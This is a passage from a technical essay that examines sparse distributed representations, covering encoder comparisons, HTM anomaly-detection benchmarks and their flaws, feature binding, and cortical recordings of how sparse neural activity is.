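| Competitive sparse codes | assigns each group a patch of the image and picks the learned prototype that matches it best |
| Random projections | gives every unit fixed random connections and picks the strongest in each group |
| Random reference | ignores the image |

Ramos and colleagues scored the codes on two qualities. The first is how evenly a method uses its elements. If element j accounts for a share qⱼ of all activity, the score is the entropy

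H = −Σ qⱼ log qⱼ / log 1,024

which is 1 when all elements are active equally often. High scores can be misleading. An entropy of 0.9 is what a code would have if it used 512 elements equally and never used the other half.

The second quality is how well the codes preserve similarity, for which they used four measures.

- *Class separation* is the average overlap between images of the same digit minus the average overlap between images of different digits.
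- The *impostor margin* is similar, but compares each digit only with the one most easily confused with it.
- *Neighbour accuracy* is the share of an image's 30 nearest neighbours, by overlap, that show the same digit.
- *Structure preservation* is the rank correlation between the similarity of two images' pixels and the overlap of their codes.

Most of these measures involved a trade-off. The Gumbel autoencoder achieved the highest class separation and impostor margins, but mainly in settings that used the elements unevenly. Dictionary learning was the worst of the trained methods at preserving similarity, probably because cutting its graded weights down to 16 active elements destroyed much of what it had learned. Only competitive sparse codes, the method from the 2023 paper on associative memory cited earlier, exceeded an entropy of 0.9 while preserving a meaningful amount of similarity.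 The random reference used the elements almost perfectly evenly and, as expected, preserved no similarity.

Ramos and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sparsity and information, but every code had exactly 16 active elements. The trade-off is more accurately between even use and similarity, and the experiment can't show what happens when the activity fraction changes.

Neighbour accuracy was the exception, since it tended to rise as use became more even. Only competitive sparse codes with patches concentrated near the centre of the image consistently beat the raw pixels on this measure.

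Two imaginary codes show how both results can be true. In the first, all images of a digit have the same code. Class separation is perfect, but the ten digits use at most 160 elements, so the entropy is only 0.73. In the second, each digit has about 102 elements of its own, and each image activates 16 of them at random. The elements are used almost equally often, but two images of the same digit share only 2.5 active elements on average, so class separation is low. Neighbour accuracy is still excellent, because images of different digits share no active elements. A memory that finds the nearest stored item could work well with the second code despite its low class separation.

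The test is too small to settle which encoder is best. MNIST digits are simple, centred and all about the same size, and Ramos and colleagues scored the codes on the same 1,000 images they used for training. Placing patches near the centre also takes advantage of knowing where the digits are. Two of the three researchers invented competitive sparse codes, so an independent test on new and more varied images would be more convincing. Including the spatial pooler, which this comparison left out, would also be useful.

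## In what sense the format is independent of the input

Encoders exist that turn numbers, dates, map positions, words and images into SDRs. Calling SDRs a "universal" format can mean at least three things, and the evidence for them differs a lot.

- An SDR can represent any kind of data.
- One learning algorithm can process all of these SDRs without changes.
- A system can compare or combine SDRs that come from different senses.

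A temperature reading, a word and an image make useful test cases because their encoders have so little in common.

### Representing any data

An SDR can trivially represent any data, because a program could give every distinct item its own random code. Etaler's *Introduction to HTM Algorithms* explains that HTM needs its data converted into SDRs because it accepts only binary input.

Many other formats are just as general, but a format for learning has to do more than hold the data. A computer stores temperatures, words and images as strings of bits. It can also compress an image without losing any detail, but two similar images may produce very different files, so the compressed files are poor data to learn from.

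### Running one learner on all of it

HTM's sequence memory predicts the next input from earlier ones. It gives each unit of the spatial pooler a column of cells, and which cell fires depends on what came before. The letter B therefore has one code in A-B-C and another in X-B-Y, so the memory can predict C in the first sequence and Y in the second. *Continuous online sequence learning with an unsupervised neural network model* (2017) describes this memory running on two types of data, where only the encoder had to suit the type. Categories went through a random encoder, and dated numbers went through encoders for the value and the time.

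One algorithm can run on different kinds of data, but it won't necessarily learn anything useful from all of them. A sequence memory can learn from temperatures and words because both arrive in sequences with patterns, but it has nothing to predict in a single image, which has no next input. Recognising a digit requires codes that stay similar when the digit moves a few pixels. An encoder that assigns each group of elements to a fixed patch of the image doesn't guarantee this. The best fraction of active elements also varies from task to task.

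### Comparing and combining the senses

SDRs from different encoders have no natural similarity to one another. Element 95 is active for temperatures from 75 to 95°F in Purdy's code, but it is a position on a grid of text snippets in the word code, so if it is active in both, that is a coincidence. A random code for "hot" would overlap no more with 95°F than with 5°F.

A system can still combine such codes by joining them end to end, as the taxi forecaster did with passenger counts and times, or by learning which ones belong together. For example, Willshaw's grid could store the code for 90°F as a cue and the code for "hot" as its target. The cue has 21 active elements. If an output element needed active connections to only 15 of them, the grid would recall "hot" for any temperature from 84 to 96°F, because the codes for these temperatures all share at least 15 active elements with the cue.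 Overmann proposes a similar link between perception and language, in which a memory maps many overlapping codes for different impressions of red to one fixed code for the word.

The shared format is convenient here because the same memory can take either kind of code as a cue or a target. But the link between a picture of a dog and the word "dog" comes from learning, because the format doesn't make their codes similar.

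### The argument from the cortex

In a 1978 essay, the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle pointed out that the neocortex has a similar structure everywhere and proposed that all its areas perform the same basic operation. On this view, visual cortex handles vision mainly because it receives input from the eyes. If the same circuit can process sight, sound and touch, all three probably reach it in a common kind of code. In *The Thousand Brains Project*, Clay, Leadholm and Hawkins (2024) extend the idea to language and conceptual thought and call the common algorithm "one of the most important discoveries about the brain", though it is still a hypothesis.

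The most striking evidence for this independence comes from ferrets. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT operated on newborn animals so that nerve fibres from the eye grew into the auditory thalamus, which normally passes signals from the ears to auditory cortex. In 2000, Jitendra Sharma, Alessandra Angelucci and Sur reported that many cells in the rewired auditory cortex responded to lines at particular angles, as cells in visual cortex do. These cells also formed a map of angles across the cortical surface.

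In the same year, Laurie von Melchner, Sarah Pallas and Sur tested whether such animals could see with this cortex. They rewired one hemisphere and trained the ferrets to go to one spout after a sound and another after a light shown only to the normal hemisphere. When they later showed a light to the rewired hemisphere, the ferrets usually went to the spout for light, so the animals apparently experienced the signal as seen rather than heard.

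However, the rewired cortex did not become normal visual cortex. Its map of angles was less orderly, its internal connections kept some of their auditory layout, and the animals saw less detail through it. Some of this may be because the rerouted fibres come mostly from retinal cells with coarse resolution, but the cortex itself also seems to have imposed limits. The surgery also took place at birth, so the experiment shows what a developing sensory area can learn to do but doesn't show that mature areas are interchangeable.

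Normal areas also differ from one another. Primary visual cortex in primates has an unusually thick layer 4, the main layer for incoming signals, and far more neurons under each square millimetre than most other areas. Motor cortex has only a faint layer 4. In 2018, Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues compared gene activity in visual cortex and a frontal motor area in mice. The two areas shared most of their inhibitory neuron types, but most of their excitatory types were different.

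A defender of Mountcastle can reply that these areas run one algorithm with different settings. That may be right, but it is a weaker claim than saying that one learner works unchanged on every kind of input. Even if the cortex were perfectly uniform, its common code might not be an SDR.

### HTM on 58 data streams

Numenta tested HTM on data from many sources with the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark (NAB), which measures how well a program spots unusual events in a stream of numbers. *Evaluating Real-time Anomaly Detection Algorithms* (Lavin and Ahmad, 2015) describes the benchmark. Its 58 files hold about 365,000 records, including server loads, machine temperatures, social media activity and some artificial data. A detector must read each file in order, without looking ahead, and use the same settings for every file. The first 15% of each file is for learning only.

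Each labelled anomaly has a window around it. The windows take up a tenth of a file, so a file of 4,000 records with two anomalies has two windows of 200 records. Only the first alarm in a window counts, and it earns more points the earlier it comes. False alarms and missed windows lose points. If a detector's total is S, its final score is

100 × (S − S₀) / (S₁ − S₀)

where S₀ is the total for a detector that never raises an alarm and S₁ is the total for a perfect one.

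Ahmad and Purdy (2016), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection for Streaming Analytics*, explain how the HTM detector works.

1. HTM predicts the next SDR. If it expects several possible inputs, the prediction is their union.
2. When the input arrives, the detector calculates the share of its active elements that HTM failed to predict. If HTM predicted 30 of 40 active elements, this raw score is 0.25.
3. The detector compares the average of the last 10 raw scores with the mean and standard deviation of the last 8,000. With the settings that Ahmad and Purdy recommend, it raises an alarm when the recent average is about 4.3 standard deviations above the mean.

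The last step, the anomaly likelihood, prevents constant alarms in streams that are always hard to predict. It would work with any detector that produces a score.

HTM scored 64.7 in the first test, ahead of detectors from Twitter (47.1) and Etsy (35.7). It was the only one of the three to flag a subtle change in one machine's temperature readings that came before a breakdown. A detector that gave random scores reached 16.8, because NAB sets each detector's alarm threshold to maximise its score on the same data.

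Later scores come from Numenta and from htm-community's *The Numenta Anomaly Benchmark*, a version of the benchmark that volunteers maintain.

| Detector | Score |
|---|---|
| ARTime | 74.9 |
| HTM, Numenta's program | 69.7 to 70.5 |
| CAD OSE | 69.9 |
| HTM, volunteers' program (htm.core) | 63.1 |
| KNN CAD | 58.0 |
| HTM, Java program | 56.8 |
| HTM without the anomaly likelihood | 53.6 |
| Simple threshold | 50.8 |
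| Twitter | 47.1 |

ARTime had taken the lead by February 2022, according to a thread on Numenta's forum. KNN CAD makes no predictions, as *Conformalized density- and distance-based anomaly detection in time-series data* (2016) points out. The scores of different HTM programs vary by more than 13 points, so small gaps between detectors probably mean little.

HTM's predictions explain only part of its result. The simple threshold in the table, a component of Numenta's own detector, scores 50.8 alone. Without the anomaly likelihood, the HTM detector scores only slightly higher. *Neuroscience-Inspired Algorithms for the Predictive Maintenance of Manufacturing Systems* (2021) found a similar though smaller effect on data from failing roller bearings, where adding a likelihood step to plain HTM raised its score from 59.75 to 66.38.

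Context seems to have contributed even less. *Attempting the Numenta Anomaly Benchmark* (2016), a programmer's blog post, reports a score of 64.6 for a version of HTM that makes each prediction from the current input alone, compared with 65.3 for Numenta's full model at the time. In further tests with the blog's own scoring program, giving each column 32 cells so that the memory could use context lowered the score by 2.6 points. Removing the time of day from the input lowered it by 3.8. In these tests, the designer's choice to encode the time therefore helped more than the memory's ability to track sequences.

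The benchmark also has serious problems. Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, found that a single line of code could solve most of its examples. Its widely used New York taxi file has five labelled anomalies, but they identified at least seven other events that deserved a label just as much, including Independence Day and a protest march. A detector that noticed those events would lose points for false alarms. They recommend that researchers abandon the dataset.

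The one-line solutions are less damaging to HTM than they sound, because a person can choose a different line and different constants for each file, while HTM had to use one setting for all 58. The wrong labels are a bigger problem, since they make any ranking doubtful. The scoring also makes rankings doubtful. Freeman, Merriman and colleagues, in *Experimental Comparison and Survey of Twelve Time Series Anomaly Detection Algorithms*, found that the reward for early alarms can outweigh the penalty for many false ones. On data with seasonal patterns, one method came first of 12 under NAB's rules and eleventh under a standard measure. Schmidl, Wenig and Papenbrock (2022), in *Anomaly Detection in Time Series*, compared 71 algorithms on 967 series and found none that was best for everything.

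NAB is also a narrow test of universality. Every file is a list of timestamped numbers, so HTM could use the same pair of encoders throughout. The result is decent evidence that the same encoders and learner can handle numbers from many sources, but NAB doesn't test them on words or images.

### Who supplies the similarity

The most serious objection to calling SDRs universal is that they depend on the encoder to capture which inputs are similar. If a program shuffled Purdy's 100 temperature steps before encoding them, every temperature would still get an SDR with 21 active elements, and HTM would run exactly as before. But 50°F might overlap with 12°F and 87°F instead of 49°F and 51°F, so what the system learned about 50°F would carry over to the wrong temperatures. Both encoders produce valid SDRs, and only a person who understands temperature can say which is right.

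Dense embeddings are at least as general as SDRs. Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each one a dense vector. In 2020, Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them much as a language model processes tokens. In 2021, OpenAI's CLIP learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to give each image a vector similar to that of its caption. These vectors let us compare an image directly with a piece of text, which SDRs from separate encoders do not. Similar models are also used for anomaly detection, and *TAB* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes detectors based on language models and on models pretrained on time series.

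These systems also depend on human choices, such as how to split the text or image and what to train on. But they learn most of the similarity from data, so nobody has to decide in advance which features of a dog matter.

Supporters of SDRs have three replies. The first is that animals have encoders too. Purdy compares encoders to sense organs, and the eye and the ear evolved long before any individual learned to use them. This is a fair defence of having encoders, but it implies that the learner is not independent of its input. The second is that encoders can learn, as the fly-inspired network for words did. The third is that a program can convert existing dense embeddings into SDRs, but in that case the dense network has already found the similarities.

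The third reply is that SDRs are useful for what a system can do with them after encoding, such as storing codes in one step in simple hardware. Overmann adds that they make it easy to recognise an unknown item, because a random sparse code almost never comes close to a stored one, whereas a search among dense embeddings nearly always returns some best match. The contrast is overstated, since a dense system can also reject matches below a threshold, and codes from real encoders aren't random. But this is still the best defence, because it relies on practical advantages, which have to be shown for each use, and no longer requires SDRs to be the only universal format.

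### Which colour goes with which shape

A general format has to represent which features belong together, as well as similarity. Suppose a scene contains a red square and a blue circle, and a system describes it with the union of its codes for "red", "square", "blue" and "circle". A blue square and a red circle would produce the same union, so the union shows which colours and shapes are present but not which colour belongs to which shape.

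*Binding* computes a code for a combination from the codes of its parts. The alternative is to assign every combination its own code, which works for a few colours and shapes, but objects with five properties and ten possible values for each would need 100,000 codes.

In hyperdimensional computing, a common method uses dense vectors of +1s and −1s and multiplies them element by element. Here is a tiny example.

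| | Vector |
|---|---|
| red | + + − − |
| square | + − + − |
| red × square | + − − + |
| red × (red × square) | + − + − |

Multiplying by "red" a second time cancels it and leaves "square". To describe the whole scene, the system adds red × square to blue × circle. To find the shape of the red object, it multiplies the sum by "red", which gives "square" plus a meaningless vector, and then looks for the closest known shape. With random vectors of 10,000 elements, the result's dot product with "square" is about 10,000, while its dot product with "circle" is typically about 140, positive or negative.

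Multiplication can't bind two unrelated SDRs, because they share almost no active elements and their product is nearly empty. Codes divided into groups with one active element in each, like the image codes with 16 groups of 64, can be bound by addition instead. In each group, the system adds the positions of the two active elements, starting again from 0 after 63. If "red" has position 5 active in some group and "square" has position 60, the bound code has position 1. Subtracting 5 from 1, with the same wraparound, recovers position 60 for "square".

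The bound code still has 16 active elements, and it preserves similarity between parts. If "red" and "crimson" agree in 12 groups, so do "red square" and "crimson square". The system can also query the union of the two bound codes. After it subtracts "red" from the union, all 16 active elements of "square" are present, compared with an average of about 0.5 active elements for an unrelated shape. However, "red square" overlaps with "red" no more than expected by chance, so the system must unbind the code to find its parts.

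Overmann also wants to recover the separate codes from a union. This is unreliable when elements stand for features, because the union can contain every element of an item that was never stored. Overmann therefore uses SDRs for perception but random codes for symbols such as words. The elements of a random code have no individual meaning, so any sufficiently large part of the code identifies the whole symbol. With 10 active elements out of 2,000, the chance that the union of two random codes contains a third is less than 1 in 10^21.

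Random codes let a system recover the members of a union, but they don't solve the problem of the coloured shapes, because the four words still have the same union in both scenes. The system also needs binding, or a separate code for "red square" and a memory that links it to its parts.

Overmann's proposal also weakens the idea of a common format. Perceptual codes and symbols have the same form, and one memory can store both, but overlap indicates similarity only between perceptual codes. In semantic folding, "apple" overlaps with "fruit", whereas Overmann's system represents their similarity through links between the symbols in memory, without overlap. A program therefore has to identify which kind of SDR it has received before it can interpret an overlap.

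### Monty's message format

In Hawkins's more recent work, the common format is a message format rather than a neural code. The Thousand Brains Project, which began at Numenta, is building Monty, a learning system that explores objects by moving sensors over them. Its sensor modules convert raw input into messages, which its learning modules use to build models of objects and recognise them. Each message follows the Cortical Messaging Protocol, identifying a feature or object and giving its *pose*, meaning its location and orientation.

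By default, Monty doesn't use SDRs. Its models of objects are graphs of features at points in three-dimensional space. Clay and colleagues say they deliberately left out many biological details to make the system easier to visualise, debug and understand. Modules can work in any way internally as long as they send and accept the right messages. The project's documentation gives the example of one developer building modules for drones and another building them for a smart home. The Thousand Brains Project's *Long-Term Goals and Principles* lists sparsity among the earlier ideas that the project aims to add eventually.

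In the forum thread *Any ongoing efforts of bring SDR to monty?*, a user, Tech_LingQi, asked the team about the omission. Viviane Clay replied that they had tried SDRs, HTM and a model of the brain's grid cells at the start but had "hit some roadblocks". No use case since then had required SDRs, she said, so adding them was not a priority. The team had built an optional feature that uses SDRs as object labels, with overlapping labels for similar objects, and would welcome an SDR-based learning module from someone else.

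This shows that Hawkins's own project could pursue a general learning system, with a common format between its parts, without using SDRs for that format. It doesn't show that SDRs fail, since the team chose what was convenient for its current goals. Monty's format has its own restriction, because every message needs a pose, which is a location and orientation. A patch of an image naturally has one, and a temperature reading can have one if the sensor is at a known place. It is much less clear what the pose of a word would be. Clay and colleagues believe that abstract concepts have a spatial structure too, but modelling language is still one of the project's goals.

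## How sparse activity in cortex is

Monty doesn't use SDRs, so the cortex remains the main example of a general learner that does. It is an example only if few cortical neurons are active at once. Theorists predicted this sparse activity decades before anyone could record from enough neurons to check.

### What efficient coding predicts

In 1961, Barlow proposed that the senses remove redundancy from their input. Neighbouring points in a scene usually have similar brightness, so reporting each one separately would waste *spikes*, the brief electrical pulses neurons use to signal. The eye removes some of this redundancy. *Surround suppression and sparse coding in visual and barrel cortices* explains that a cell in the retina responds to the difference in light between a small spot and its surroundings, so the two effects cancel under uniform light. But according to *Efficient Temporal Coding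 in the Early Visual System*, the early stages of vision remove mainly the correlations between pairs of points. Edges, in which many points line up, remain in the signal that reaches the cortex.

In 1996, Bruno Olshausen and David Field built a model of what the cortex might do next. It is the sparse-coding method from the first section, which fits an image patch I with elements φᵢ and coefficients aᵢ by minimising

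E = Σ (I(x, y) − Σ aᵢφᵢ(x, y))² + λ Σ |aᵢ|

Here λ sets the balance between the squared error, summed over all pixels, and the penalty on the coefficients. Olshausen and Field also used other penalties with a similar effect. For each of many thousands of patches, the program finds the best coefficients for the current elements, then adjusts the elements slightly to reduce the remaining error.

A patch of 4 by 4 pixels shows why this favours edges and lines. Suppose the four pixels in one column are 1 and the rest are 0. The squared values of each element must add up to 1, because otherwise the model could shrink the coefficients by enlarging the elements. If each element is a single pixel, the patch needs four coefficients of 1, and the penalty is 4λ. An element shaped like the column has four values of ½ and needs one coefficient of 2, so the penalty is 2λ. Both descriptions are exact, so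 line-shaped elements reduce the total penalty when lines are common.

The model was trained on photographs of natural scenes and learned small patterns of light and dark stripes, each with its own position, angle and width. These resemble the patterns that best excite *simple cells* in primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes. The cost function has no term for edges, so this result strongly supported the idea.

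The match was imperfect, however, because real simple cells have more varied patterns, including small round spots, as Zylberberg, Murphy and DeWeese (2011) point out in *A Sparse Coding Model with Synaptically Local Plasticity and Spiking Neurons*. A later model by Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer reproduced the full variety by limiting the number of active units instead of their total activity. Both models were also weak as accounts of the brain, because each connection needed information about many distant units to learn. Zylberberg and colleagues built a network of spiking units in which each connection learns only from the two units it joins, and it also reproduced the variety.

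Sparse coding can also predict the effects of unusual visual experience. Hunt, Dayan and Goodhill (2013), in *Sparse Coding Can Predict Primary Visual Cortex Receptive Field Changes*, trained three such models on input that imitated six kinds of abnormal rearing. In every case, the patterns the models learned changed in much the same way as the receptive fields of animals.

But these models predict which patterns excite neurons, and provide much less information about how many are active. *Neural correlates of sparse coding and dimensionality reduction* explains that a coefficient counted as sparse if it took very small or very large values more often than it would under a bell-shaped distribution. Many different activity fractions satisfy that condition. The spiking network of Zylberberg and colleagues described a patch of 256 pixels with about 75 spikes from 1,536 units, so at most about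 5% of units were active. They had chosen the average firing rate in advance, so the 5% is not a prediction about the brain.

### Population and lifetime sparseness

*Population sparseness* is how small a share of neurons responds to one stimulus, while *lifetime sparseness* is how small a share of stimuli one neuron responds to. An SDR requires population sparseness, but a researcher with one electrode can only measure lifetime sparseness.

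Because firing rates are graded, researchers often use an index that needs no cut-off between active and inactive. For n firing rates rᵢ, Alessandro Treves and Edmund Rolls defined

a = (Σ rᵢ / n)² / (Σ rᵢ² / n)

This is the square of the average rate divided by the average squared rate. Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, rescaled it to run from 0 to 1:

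S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/n)

S is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when only one is above zero. For example, ten rates might be 30, 10, 5, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 spikes per second.

1. The average is 5, and its square is 25.
2. The squares add up to 1,032, so their average is 103.2.
3. Dividing 25 by 103.2 gives a = 0.24.
4. S is therefore (1 − 0.24) / 0.9, or 0.84.

The value 0.84 is a population sparseness if the rates are the responses of ten neurons to the same image, and a lifetime sparseness if they are the responses of one neuron to ten images.

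For a binary code with w of n elements active, a is exactly w/n. Vinje and Gallant therefore call a the "activity fraction", but for graded rates it does not equal the share of active elements. In the example, a is 24%, although 70% of the rates are above zero and only 10% are above half the highest rate. The exponential distribution of rates that Rolls reports for several brain areas has an S of about 0.5, the same as a binary code with half its elements active.

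The two kinds of sparseness are easy to confuse because their averages can be the same. If a table has a row for each neuron and a column for each stimulus, and every entry is either active or inactive, the average share of active entries per row must equal the average share per column. The spread around that average can still differ greatly between rows and columns. If the same 2% of neurons fired for every stimulus and the rest never did, the population would be sparse at every moment, but its activity would carry no information about the stimulus. An SDR requires a small set of active neurons that changes with the input.

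### Recordings from visual cortex

Vinje and Gallant used electrodes to record 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaque monkeys. The monkeys kept their eyes still while a film imitated the input a neuron would receive as an animal looked around a natural scene. Each V1 neuron has a *receptive field*, a small region of the visual field in which a stimulus can make it fire. When the film covered only this region, the average lifetime S was 41%. When the film was four times as wide, S rose to 62%. In the cells they analysed for this effect, the wider film changed the response in 29% of frames, and decreases were about 4.5 times as common as increases.

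The result clearly shows that context makes V1 neurons more selective, but not that they are very selective. A binary neuron with an S of 62% would be active in about 38% of frames. Part of the selectivity comes from timing, because many neurons fire a burst when the eye lands on a new spot and then fire less. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses within each simulated pause of the eye, the two S values fell to 23% and 45%.

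They concluded that V1 uses a sparse code matched to the structure of natural scenes. One of their control experiments weakens the evidence for the match to natural scenes. In 22 neurons, random sequences of striped patterns produced about the same sparseness as the natural films, at least for the two smaller film sizes they compared.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) measured population sparseness directly in *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes*. They used a virus to make neurons produce a protein that glows when they fire, then filmed the glow through a microscope. They recorded 1,225 neurons in one awake macaque and 982 in another, in a patch of V1 less than a millimetre across. Each monkey saw 2,250 natural images three times.

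Tang and colleagues counted a neuron as strongly active if its response to an image was more than half of its highest response to any image. On average, an image strongly activated 0.49% of neurons in the first monkey (about six cells) and 0.42% in the second (about four). The average neuron was strongly active for 0.49% of images in the first monkey and 0.41% in the second. This agreement follows from the arithmetic, since both averages come from the same table of responses, but they present it as evidence that lifetime and population sparseness are comparable.

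They then tested how much the strongest responses reveal about the image. A program averaged the population's responses to two showings of each image, then guessed the image from the response to a third showing by finding the closest average. A random guess would be right 0.04% of the time.

| Responses the program could use | First monkey | Second monkey |
|---|---|---|
| All | 54% correct | 38% correct |
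| Strongest 0.5% only | 28% | 21% |
| All except the strongest 0.5% | about half of the full score | about half of the full score |
| All except the strongest 5% | almost none correct | almost none correct |

A tiny share of responses therefore carried about half of the decodable information, but a code that set all the weaker responses to zero would lose about half of the program's accuracy. To reach 99% of its full score, the program needed the strongest 40% of responses in the first monkey and the strongest 30% in the second.

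The two figures of 0.5% in this work also refer to different things. The decoding test ranked responses by absolute size across all neurons and images. When Tang and colleagues instead ranked them relative to each neuron's peak, the program needed the top 1.5% to reach half of its full score. In both versions the program was also given the strength of each remaining response, so the test doesn't show that the set of active neurons would be enough without their firing rates.

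Six active cells would make a fragile SDR by Purdy's standard, which calls for at least 20 to 25 active cells. This isn't a serious problem for the theory, because the microscope covered only a small patch of V1, and an image that fills the visual field would activate cells in many patches of that size.

### Recordings from hearing and touch

Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador (2008), in *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, recorded 145 neurons in the primary auditory cortex of awake rats while playing tones, pitch sweeps, noise bursts and natural sounds. In any 50-millisecond window, fewer than 5% of neurons raised their firing rate by more than 20 spikes per second. This threshold is low, since 20 spikes per second over 50 milliseconds is only one extra spike.

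Half of the neurons showed no significant change in firing for any of the sounds in that analysis. The others often responded briefly, and only about a quarter of the significant responses exceeded 20 spikes per second. Narrow tuning did not explain the sparseness, since many responsive neurons reacted to a wide range of pitches.

Activity was also very uneven when no sound was playing, with about 16% of the neurons producing half of all the spikes. This unevenness makes a population look sparse without helping it represent anything, as with the 2% of neurons that always fire in the example above. The 5% figure mostly avoids this problem because it counts changes from each neuron's normal rate. But the most responsive cells tended to have the narrow spikes typical of inhibitory neurons, which mainly restrain their neighbours. Activity may therefore be even sparser among the excitatory cells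 that send signals to other areas.

In touch, most of the evidence comes from barrel cortex, which receives signals from a rodent's whiskers. Recordings have found that 10% to 20% of neurons fire at least once after a stimulus, according to *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, which presents a detailed computer model of this kind of tissue. Most neurons that respond to a single whisker flick fire only one spike.

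In 2012, Alison Barth and James Poulet reviewed recordings from the primary sensory areas and found that a minority of neurons produced most of the spikes. Neurons in the upper layers fired much less than those in the middle and deep layers, and some were silent. *Distributed Bayesian Computation and Self-Organized Learning in Sheets of Spiking Neurons* likewise describes the upper layers as much quieter than layer 4, which supplies much of their input. According to Barth and Poulet, many upper-layer neurons receive input from the stimulus that changes their voltage without making them fire.

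Tang and colleagues imaged only layer 2, where sparse activity is most likely. Their figure comes from a sensory area and can't be generalized to the deeper layers, and even less to areas that deal with language or planning, so it doesn't show that the whole neocortex uses SDRs.

### How the method shapes the number

The results range from below 1% to about 20%, partly because researchers have counted different things.

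| Recording | Time window | What counts as active | Share of neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey V1, Tang and colleagues | 1 second | more than half of the cell's own peak | 0.4% to 0.5% |
| Rat auditory cortex, Hromádka and colleagues | 50 milliseconds | over 20 spikes per second above normal | below 5% |
| The same | 50 milliseconds | any significant increase | about 10% |
| Rodent barrel cortex | after a stimulus | at least one spike | 10% to 20% |

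The time window alone can greatly change how sparse activity appears. A neuron that fires at random, twice a second on average, has about a 10% chance of firing in a given 50 milliseconds and an 86% chance of firing in a given second. A population of such neurons would look sparse over 50 milliseconds and dense over a second. Comparing these numbers with an SDR requires knowing how long a receiving neuron adds up its inputs.

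The half-peak rule makes a neuron look more selective when the experimenter shows more images, because the neuron's highest response tends to rise. Suppose a neuron's responses follow an exponential distribution, which has an S of only 0.5. About 9% of images will produce more than half of the highest response if the experimenter shows 100, but only about 1.9% will if the experimenter shows 2,250. The real neurons exceeded half of their highest response for 0.4% to 0.5% of images, so they were about four times more selective than the exponential neuron at 2,250 images. But a large part of the apparent gap between "super-sparse" V1 and the moderate values of Vinje and Gallant comes from the choice of measure.

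Ordinary electrodes make activity look denser than it is. They detect neurons by their spikes, so experimenters tend to find active cells and miss quiet ones. Hromádka and colleagues avoided most of this bias by using a fine glass tube that presses against the cell, which let them find neurons by touch. But they left out cells that never fired, to be sure that every cell they counted was a neuron. The true share of active neurons is therefore probably a little lower than they reported.

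Tang and colleagues' calcium imaging can make a population look either sparser or denser than it is. The population can look sparser because their indicator protein tracks firing rates well between 10 and 150 spikes per second but largely misses rates below 10. Typical rates in the rat recordings were between 2 and 3 spikes per second, so a similar population would look almost entirely inactive with this method. The population can look denser because Tang and colleagues identified neurons by their responses, so they didn't count any cell that responded to none of the 2,250 images. Their half-peak rule reduces the effect of the missing weak responses on the count of strong ones, but it can't recover the weak responses.

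Comparisons between papers can go wrong for the same reasons. *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1* (Ito, Joana and colleagues, 2022) compares its values of S with "0.49 and 0.41" from Tang and colleagues. Those numbers are percentages of images, not values of S. A binary neuron that responded to 0.49% of images would have an S above 0.99.

The animal's behaviour also affects the result. Ito and colleagues recorded 217 neurons in V1 of two macaques. When a picture suddenly appeared, 53% of the neurons responded. When the monkeys looked around the same pictures freely, 86% responded after some eye movements. Activity could still have been sparse at any given moment, because these neurons need not all have fired at the same time. In the upper layers, individual neurons became more selective during free viewing. Still, an experiment that only flashed images would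 have missed about a third of the neurons that take part in natural vision.

### Evidence for denser activity

In 2011, Ben Willmore, James Mazer and Jack Gallant found that, in macaques viewing natural images, lifetime sparseness did not increase from V1 through V2 to V4, a later area whose neurons respond to curves, textures and colours. One might expect an increase if the visual system maximized sparseness. Firing rates in all three areas had a roughly exponential distribution, which carries the most information for a given average firing rate. The areas may therefore balance information against the number of spikes rather than maximize sparseness itself.

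Evidence from development also seemed to contradict sparse coding. Pietro Berkes and colleagues found that activity in V1 of young ferrets became less sparse as the animals gained visual experience, whereas well-known sparse-coding models became sparser as they learned. *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* (2013) reported that some models of this type also become less sparse during learning. If sparse coding is compatible with both rising and falling sparseness, the trend during development isn't evidence for or against it.

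The most detailed recent challenge is *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, by Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026). They recorded spikes from neurons in macaque V1 and V4 and trained a neural network to predict each neuron's response to an image. They kept the 443 V1 neurons and 205 V4 neurons whose responses the network predicted well, then used the network to estimate how those neurons would respond to 1.2 million images, far more than they could show a monkey.

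They measured lifetime sparseness by *skewness*, which is high when a neuron responds weakly to most images and strongly to a few. They classed neurons with a skewness below 2, the value for an exponential distribution, as non-sparse. These made up 315 of the V1 neurons (71%) and 168 of the V4 neurons (82%). The values formed a continuum, and in an earlier version of the paper, Franke, Karantzas and colleagues (2025) described the cut-off as "inherently arbitrary".

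The non-sparse neurons responded to many images and also tended to fire steadily when the screen was grey. Certain features raised their firing above this level, and other, equally specific features lowered it. For example, a V4 neuron might fire more for a particular curve and less for a particular texture. The images that most suppressed a neuron resembled one another about as much as the images that most excited it, so the suppression was not just a general drop in firing. Karantzas and colleagues found the same pattern in three visual areas of mice.

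Suppression is a more serious difficulty for SDRs than a high activity fraction. In a binary code with few active elements, a neuron at its resting rate and a neuron suppressed by a stimulus would both become 0. If the suppression carries information, as these results suggest, turning the activity into an SDR would discard that information. The code could include a second element for each neuron, which switches on when the neuron's rate falls below normal, but the brain has no such element unless another neuron provides it.

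The evidence is limited because most of it rests on predicted responses, and their skewness agreed only moderately with that of the recorded responses, with correlations of 0.54 in V1 and 0.66 in V4. Some disagreement is unsurprising, since the recorded values came from only 75 images in V1 and 150 in V4. The probes also detected neurons by their spikes, so they probably missed many of the quietest cells. The analysis included only about half of the V4 neurons because the network could not predict the responses of the rest well enough.

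Karantzas and colleagues suggest that population activity could stay sparse even if single neurons respond broadly, as long as different neurons are active for different stimuli. This can't be true on average if sparseness is a simple count of active cells, because if neurons are active for 30% of images on average, then images activate 30% of neurons on average. It could be true if only strong responses count as active, but then the result again depends on where the cut-off is set.

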